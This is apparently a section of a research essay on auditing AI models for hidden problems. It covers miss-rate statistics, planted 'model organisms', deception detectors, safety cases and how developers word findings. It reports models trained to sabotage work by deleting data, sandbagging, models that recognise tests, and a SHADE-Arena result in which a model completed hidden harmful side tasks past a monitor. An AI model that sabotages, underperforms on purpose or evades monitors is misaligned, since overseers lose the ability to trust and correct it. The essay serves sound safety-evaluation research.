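*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports a blind game with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but a perfect score in such a small game doesn't establish a high detection rate. The automated auditor's own summary and scores identified only one of the saboteurs.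 Its notes on individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it got lost among about 2,100 transcripts.

Suppose an audit misses a fraction m of real problems. The chance that it finds the problem in all of n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score leaves open at 95% confidence:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen trials, this is close to 3/n.

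| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 (the saboteurs) | 63% |
| 14 (one for each AuditBench behaviour) | 19% |
| 56 (one for each AuditBench model) | 5.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. With no false alarms on two benign models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 78%.

A single miss in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The earlier example, in which an audit reduces a 10% risk to 0.1%, would require about 330 trials without a miss. Repeated runs on the same model don't count as separate trials. AuditBench gives each tool 896 runs, but they cover only 14 behaviours, and an audit that can't recognize one of them could fail in all 64 runs on that behaviour.

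The trials must also represent the problems the auditor wants to rule out. Three hundred successes on models that flatter users would be little evidence that an audit can detect sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to hide, and they say that studying models that conceal their aims or recognize tests is important future work. Detection rates measured on passive models may not hold for models that try to mislead an audit.

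### Planted behaviours may be unusually easy or unusually strange

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may change a small, readable part of the model's activations, while a problem that develops during ordinary training could be more spread out. A tool that finds planted behaviours might therefore miss problems that arise naturally.

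In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations, in models with about a billion parameters. To test how much the training method affects how easily a habit is found, they used seven methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Four interpretability tools still revealed the habit much more easily in some models than in others.

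The habit was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the data for one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real problem might arise. It was usually much harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. These results suggest that detection rates measured on the usual kind of planted behaviour overstate how often audits would find real problems.

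Planting behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of Pando's models to follow the same rules by a gentler method, which teaches the model to prefer one answer over another. The original models were worse at ordinary conversation than the model they came from, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from that model's. Retraining repaired much of this damage.

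The logit lens also improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that some of Pando's poor results came from damaged models rather than weak tools. Planted tests can therefore underestimate a tool as well as overestimate it, so an auditor can't correct the error by lowering every published rate.

### Knowing when a model is really deceptive

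Researchers can check an audit's answer about a planted habit, such as mentioning submarines, by reading the model's output. Deception is harder to check because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples they need to test a deception detector.

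In one test, a prompt tells the model that it is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. It may have been writing fiction for its user rather than trying to deceive anyone.

Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from Alibaba, they found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. They think the prompt had really changed its belief about its identity, in which case "I am Qwen" was a mistake and not a lie.

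Counting ambiguous cases as deception can badly distort a detection rate. Suppose researchers label 100 answers as deceptive, but 40 of them are only role-play. A detector that flags all 40 of those and 10 of the 60 real deceptions would score 50%, although it would catch only 17% of the real deceptions.

Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid the problem by training models to deceive. But training directly shapes a model's behaviour, and the same lie could come from a deliberate strategy or a simple learned response. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only to answer wrongly when it sees the name, without aiming to mislead her.

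Researchers can instead train a model on documents that present a false claim as true, then teach it to lie about that claim. They still have to check that the model believes the claim, usually by questioning it in different ways. If they also train it to hide the belief, its answers no longer show whether it holds the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may give different advice even if it won't reveal that belief, though role-play could also explain the difference.

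## Deciding which gap matters and wording the verdict

An auditor has to sum up the evidence in a verdict that other people will rely on. The verdict's claim determines whether the missing meanings or the unexplained remainder weakens it more, as four examples show.

### One client's data cannot affect another's output

Suppose several companies send requests to the same language model, and each wants assurance that the others' requests never change its answers. This is a claim that something never happens, but it concerns only where information can flow, so the auditor can trace the connections without knowing what any neuron represents. The derivation covers every value in the computation graph, so it leaves no part of the computation unaccounted for.

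The weak point is whether the graph matches the running system. Batching, limits on expert capacity and the rounding of activations can all let one request affect another. Random numbers can too, if the server draws them all from one sequence. A longer answer to one client then uses up more numbers, which may change the next client's answer.

To close this gap, the auditor needs a graph that includes the serving software. They also need a test showing that one client's results stay identical when another client's request changes. The test should catch a leak that the auditor has inserted on purpose, as Kim and colleagues require. The auditor could then sign this:

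> With version 7 of the model and the listed server settings, no client's request can change the text of another client's answer. This holds for all requests and all values of the weights. It does not cover response times, shared tools or later training on client data.

Response times need their own exclusion because a busy server keeps everyone waiting, even if the answers stay the same.

### A model internally represents that it is being tested

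A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, so auditors want to know about this recognition even if the model never writes it down. The claim is only that the recognition is present, so leaving much of the rest of the model unexplained doesn't weaken it. The greater risk is that the analysis has mislabeled something else as test recognition.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a typical case. In a long test, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Although nothing in the conversation mentioned graders, the natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into sentences, produced the phrase "reward-model scoring example" for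 the activations at one point.

The activations might represent only that the conversation looks artificial, not that it is a test. They might also reflect a style of answer common in graded training examples. The tool's output also sometimes includes made-up details.

An auditor could separate these possibilities by comparing artificial conversations that are part of a test with equally artificial ones that aren't. The auditor could then suppress the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic has run such suppression experiments. The behaviour could change in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

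The scope is also narrow. Anthropic mostly examined transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The findings therefore give no rate for ordinary conversations and no direct evidence about the released version. If both experiments succeeded, an auditor could sign this:

> In the listed test conversations, an early version of the model had activations that distinguished tests from similar conversations that were not tests. Suppressing these activations changed the model's behaviour.

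Without the experiments, the auditor can report only that a tool that sometimes invents details described the activations as those of a graded exercise.

### A model has no hidden objective

For this claim, the remainder is the weaker point. An objective could be in activity that nobody has explained, or in a minor role that an otherwise correct label leaves out.

One of the more detailed attempts to argue such a claim from a model's internals dates from 2024, when Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The sketches imagine a developer whose model might be able to sabotage its own tests. In the sketch that relies on interpretability, the developer does the following:

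1. Train sparse autoencoders on every layer and select features related to sabotage, such as deception and harmful plans.
2. Monitor these features while people use the model, and end the session if one of the most worrying features activates.
3. Tell the model either that it is in a test or that nobody is watching, steer its truth-related features so that it believes this, and check that it behaves the same way in both cases.
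4. Validate the features, or the whole procedure for finding them, on three models with planted misalignment.

The argument is clever because the developer only has to show that seriously harmful reasoning always sets off at least one alarm, not that the features are real units of the model's thinking or that they explain everything. The developer also never uses the features in training, so training can't teach the model to avoid them.

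But three planted models are far too few to show a low miss rate, even if the alarms caught all three. The favourable results in the sketch were hypothetical, and Anthropic wrote that none of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. The problem is still under discussion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on safety cases from safety-critical industries and uses deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) as one of its two worked examples.

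The detection rates that researchers have measured so far are also low. Closing the gap would take hundreds of successful trials on varied objectives, including ones that the models had learned to conceal. A small enough bound on the remainder's effect would also do, but nobody has one for a whole language model. For now, an auditor might sign this:

> The auditors searched for a hidden objective and found none. The same procedure found 32 of 56 objectives that researchers had planted.

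The second sentence belongs in the verdict because it lets readers judge how little the first one rules out.

### A dangerous skill left with a removable part

Suppose a developer trains a model with a separate module for virology and then deletes it. Nobody will use the deleted weights again, so it hardly matters what they represented. The weaker point is the remainder, meaning any virology skill that survives in the weights the developer keeps.

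The masks guarantee which weights the tagged texts could update. The model can still learn the skill from untagged texts and from texts on neighbouring subjects, and some skills, like FlexOlmo's news writing, need very little specialised data.

An auditor should compare the reduced model with one trained on filtered text, then retrain both on virology and see which recovers faster, as Shilov and colleagues did with biology. The auditor also has to test the dangerous skill itself, because predicting virology papers badly isn't the same as being unable to help with a laboratory procedure. The sentence could then be:

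> With the module deleted, the model did no better on the listed virology tests than a model trained without the tagged texts, and it relearned the subject no faster. It may still be able to use virology information included in a prompt.

The word "deleted" matters. If the developer only switches the module off, anyone who steals the weights can switch it on again.

### Which approach to favour

Some researchers want to design models to be readable from the start. Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B around named concepts, and Barbiero and colleagues dispute that readable models must be less accurate. Gao and colleagues, who trained the weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, would like to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. They think sparse and ordinary models may share circuits. If so, researchers could use the readable models to learn what to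 look for in ordinary ones. They also found that, with the same number of nonzero weights, larger models were more capable and easier to interpret.

The strongest objection is that training this way takes so much computation that Gao and colleagues themselves consider it infeasible for a leading model. This objection is serious for a general assistant, but much less so for a network that only sorts complaints.

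Other researchers want to improve post-hoc methods until they miss very little, which Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. Bushnaq and colleagues are optimistic about doing this by decomposing weights, and Cammarata is optimistic about doing it by labeling neurons. A big advantage of this approach is that it works on models that already exist.

Nanda replies that nobody knows how much of a model researchers would have to understand to rule out deception. Steady progress might also stop short of that point, since larger dictionaries left part of the unexplained remainder in Gemma 2 almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues suggest that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. If so, part of the remainder would be permanent.

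Nanda now treats interpretability as one fallible source of evidence among several, and Barez and colleagues call it one methodology among many. OpenAI takes a similar approach to measuring alignment in general. It combines fixed tests, observations from training and real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour, and it lists the weaknesses of each.

All the sources may share a blind spot. For example, OpenAI acknowledges that a model that recognizes artificial settings can distort the results of both the fixed tests and simulations built from real conversations.

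Evidence from inside the model is valuable here if it fails in different cases from the tests. For example, a model's activations might show that it is behaving well because it has detected a test. But this evidence may be less independent of the tests than it seems. The natural language autoencoder revealed the motive behind the chocolate recipes after the agent had already got the model to show the habit. If the habit had never appeared, the agent would have had no reason to look for a motive.

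Combining fallible sources of evidence is the only workable way to check for hidden objectives today. Where a claim can be derived from the architecture, the derivation is much stronger evidence. For example, a complete wiring diagram supports the claim about clients' data better than any collection of tests could.

### Tying a readable model to an ordinary one

Gao and colleagues also tried to combine the first two approaches. They took a trained dense model, trained a weight-sparse model alongside it, and connected the two with "bridges". Before each attention layer and each MLP, a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions when the computation crosses from one model to the other.

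A bridge is in effect a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. It therefore has a remainder like any other.

The researchers tested bridges on a four-layer dense model of Python code. In a text with a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single. They then translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they took code ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and shifted a signal towards its value for "while True", which needs a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

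These tests support presence claims about the dense model, because the researchers intervened in that model directly. Structural guarantees about the sparse model do not carry over to the dense one. Suppose the sparse version of the complaints network scores only the message, while the dense version also adds 0.01 points for premium customers. Their scores would match almost perfectly, but only the dense version would have a path from the account record to the score.

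A weaker guarantee could survive if someone proved that the two scores never differ by more than ε anywhere in the scope. Write D for the dense network's score, S for the sparse network's score, m for the message, and p and q for two account records. Since S ignores the record,

|D(m, p) − D(m, q)| ≤ |D(m, p) − S(m)| + |S(m) − D(m, q)| ≤ 2ε

With ε at 0.1, changing the record could move the dense network's score by at most 0.2 points. But training a bridge makes the average mismatch small without limiting the largest one. Proving a useful ε for a large model would involve the same obstacles as bounding any other remainder.

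For safety cases, Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on one narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would save a lot of computing power, but any conclusion would be limited to that kind of text, and a hidden objective could affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Combining the two kinds of evidence works better when the architectural guarantee comes first. If the company builds the branched complaints network and then labels the neurons in branch A, a wrong label cannot restore the path from the record. The automatic shutdown in Anthropic's 2024 sketch is weaker because it depends on a label being right. The software can reliably end a session whenever a certain feature activates, but only the label connects that feature with harmful plans.

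### How developers word their findings

Most statements by developers can be sorted into presence and absence claims, though developers rarely call them that. The table covers statements from the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's card describing Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The last column shows whether each statement comes with a detection rate.

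| Source | Statement | Type | Scope | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | The model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" | Presence | Some reckless actions in pursuit of users' goals | Not needed, but a false-alarm rate would help |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | "no new concerning alignment properties" | Absence | Compared with Claude Fable 5 | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" | No evidence found | Monitored internal use | No |
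| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | "generally did not see any signs of sandbagging" | No evidence found | 800 test transcripts | No |
| OpenAI | Frontier training "with no live internet access" | Absence, by design | Frontier training runs | Not needed if the isolation is complete |

The transcript check for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test) has the clearest scope. It covered 500 transcripts from biological and chemical tests and 300 from cyber tests, and a grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. Even if the grader never missed a case, the true rate could be as high as 0.6% in the first group and 1.0% in the second. If it missed half, those limits would double. If the model sandbagged by making plausible mistakes, the transcripts might contain nothing the grader could detect.

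The Opus 5 statement relies on Anthropic's earlier assessment that Fable 5, the model it used for comparison, posed very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. Finding "nothing new" in Opus 5 is less reassuring now that Anthropic is less sure about Fable 5.

Other parts of the same card help fill in the rate missing from the monitoring result. In the SHADE-Arena test, Anthropic told models to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. This monitor used the same prompt as the one for internal use. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 16–17% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25% when it couldn't.

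The other 83% may include side tasks the model failed at, as well as those the monitor caught. If the model completed half of the side tasks, for example, the monitor would have missed about a third of the completed ones. But the researchers had searched for the instructions that made the models stealthiest, so this test is harsher than ordinary use. A reader who sees both results can judge much better than one who sees only that the monitoring found nothing.

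Small changes in wording can alter a claim's scope considerably. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated three days after publication, clarifies that the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

When OpenAI describes cutting its training cluster off from the internet, it is claiming that no path connects the two. The paths here run through computers and networks instead of neurons, but the claim can fail in the same way, if someone overlooks a connection. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models try to break out. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company also recommends attacking every service a model could touch during training, such as a stored copy of internet pages.

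This containment matters because OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it has introduced safety cases. In September, OpenAI called these cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

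Outside auditors can press developers to state claims precisely enough to check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
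- Monitoring would reveal the reasoning behind it.

The last claim is about detection, and the claim about internal use is only as strong as that detection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify claims like these.

In November, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo assess the four claims over four months. Apollo's reports will list the questions it couldn't assess, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the outside evaluators have narrow access and cannot read the company's internal messages. Any verdict should state such limits in its scope,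 since auditors cannot vouch for records they haven't seen.

### A model verdict

A verdict on the branched complaints network might read as follows, with invented figures:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The account record cannot change how the network scores the message. The auditors found no sign that message scores favour premium customers by another route, such as their writing style. |
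| Scope | Version 3.1 on the company's own servers, with the listed settings. The second sentence of the claim covers only complaints in English of up to 500 words. The auditors had the code and weights but not the training data. |
| Structural argument | No path runs from the record to any value in branch A, whatever the message, the record or the weights. In 10,000 runs that changed only the record, branch A's activations stayed identical. The same test caught all 20 leaks that the auditors inserted. |
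| Remainder | Branch A could still infer premium status from the message. Neurons with tested labels supply 85% of its score on typical complaints. The other 15% has no explanation, and the auditors have no useful bound on its effect. |
| Detection rate | The auditors trained 60 copies of branch A, by varied methods, to favour writing typical of premium customers. The audit caught all 60, so its miss rate on such copies could still be as high as 4.9%. It may miss more preferences that arise in ordinary training. |
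| What would overturn it | For the first sentence of the claim, a connection missing from the diagram, or any change in branch A when only the record changes. For the second, a consistent gap between the scores of formal and informal versions of the same complaint. Retraining voids the second sentence but not the first. |
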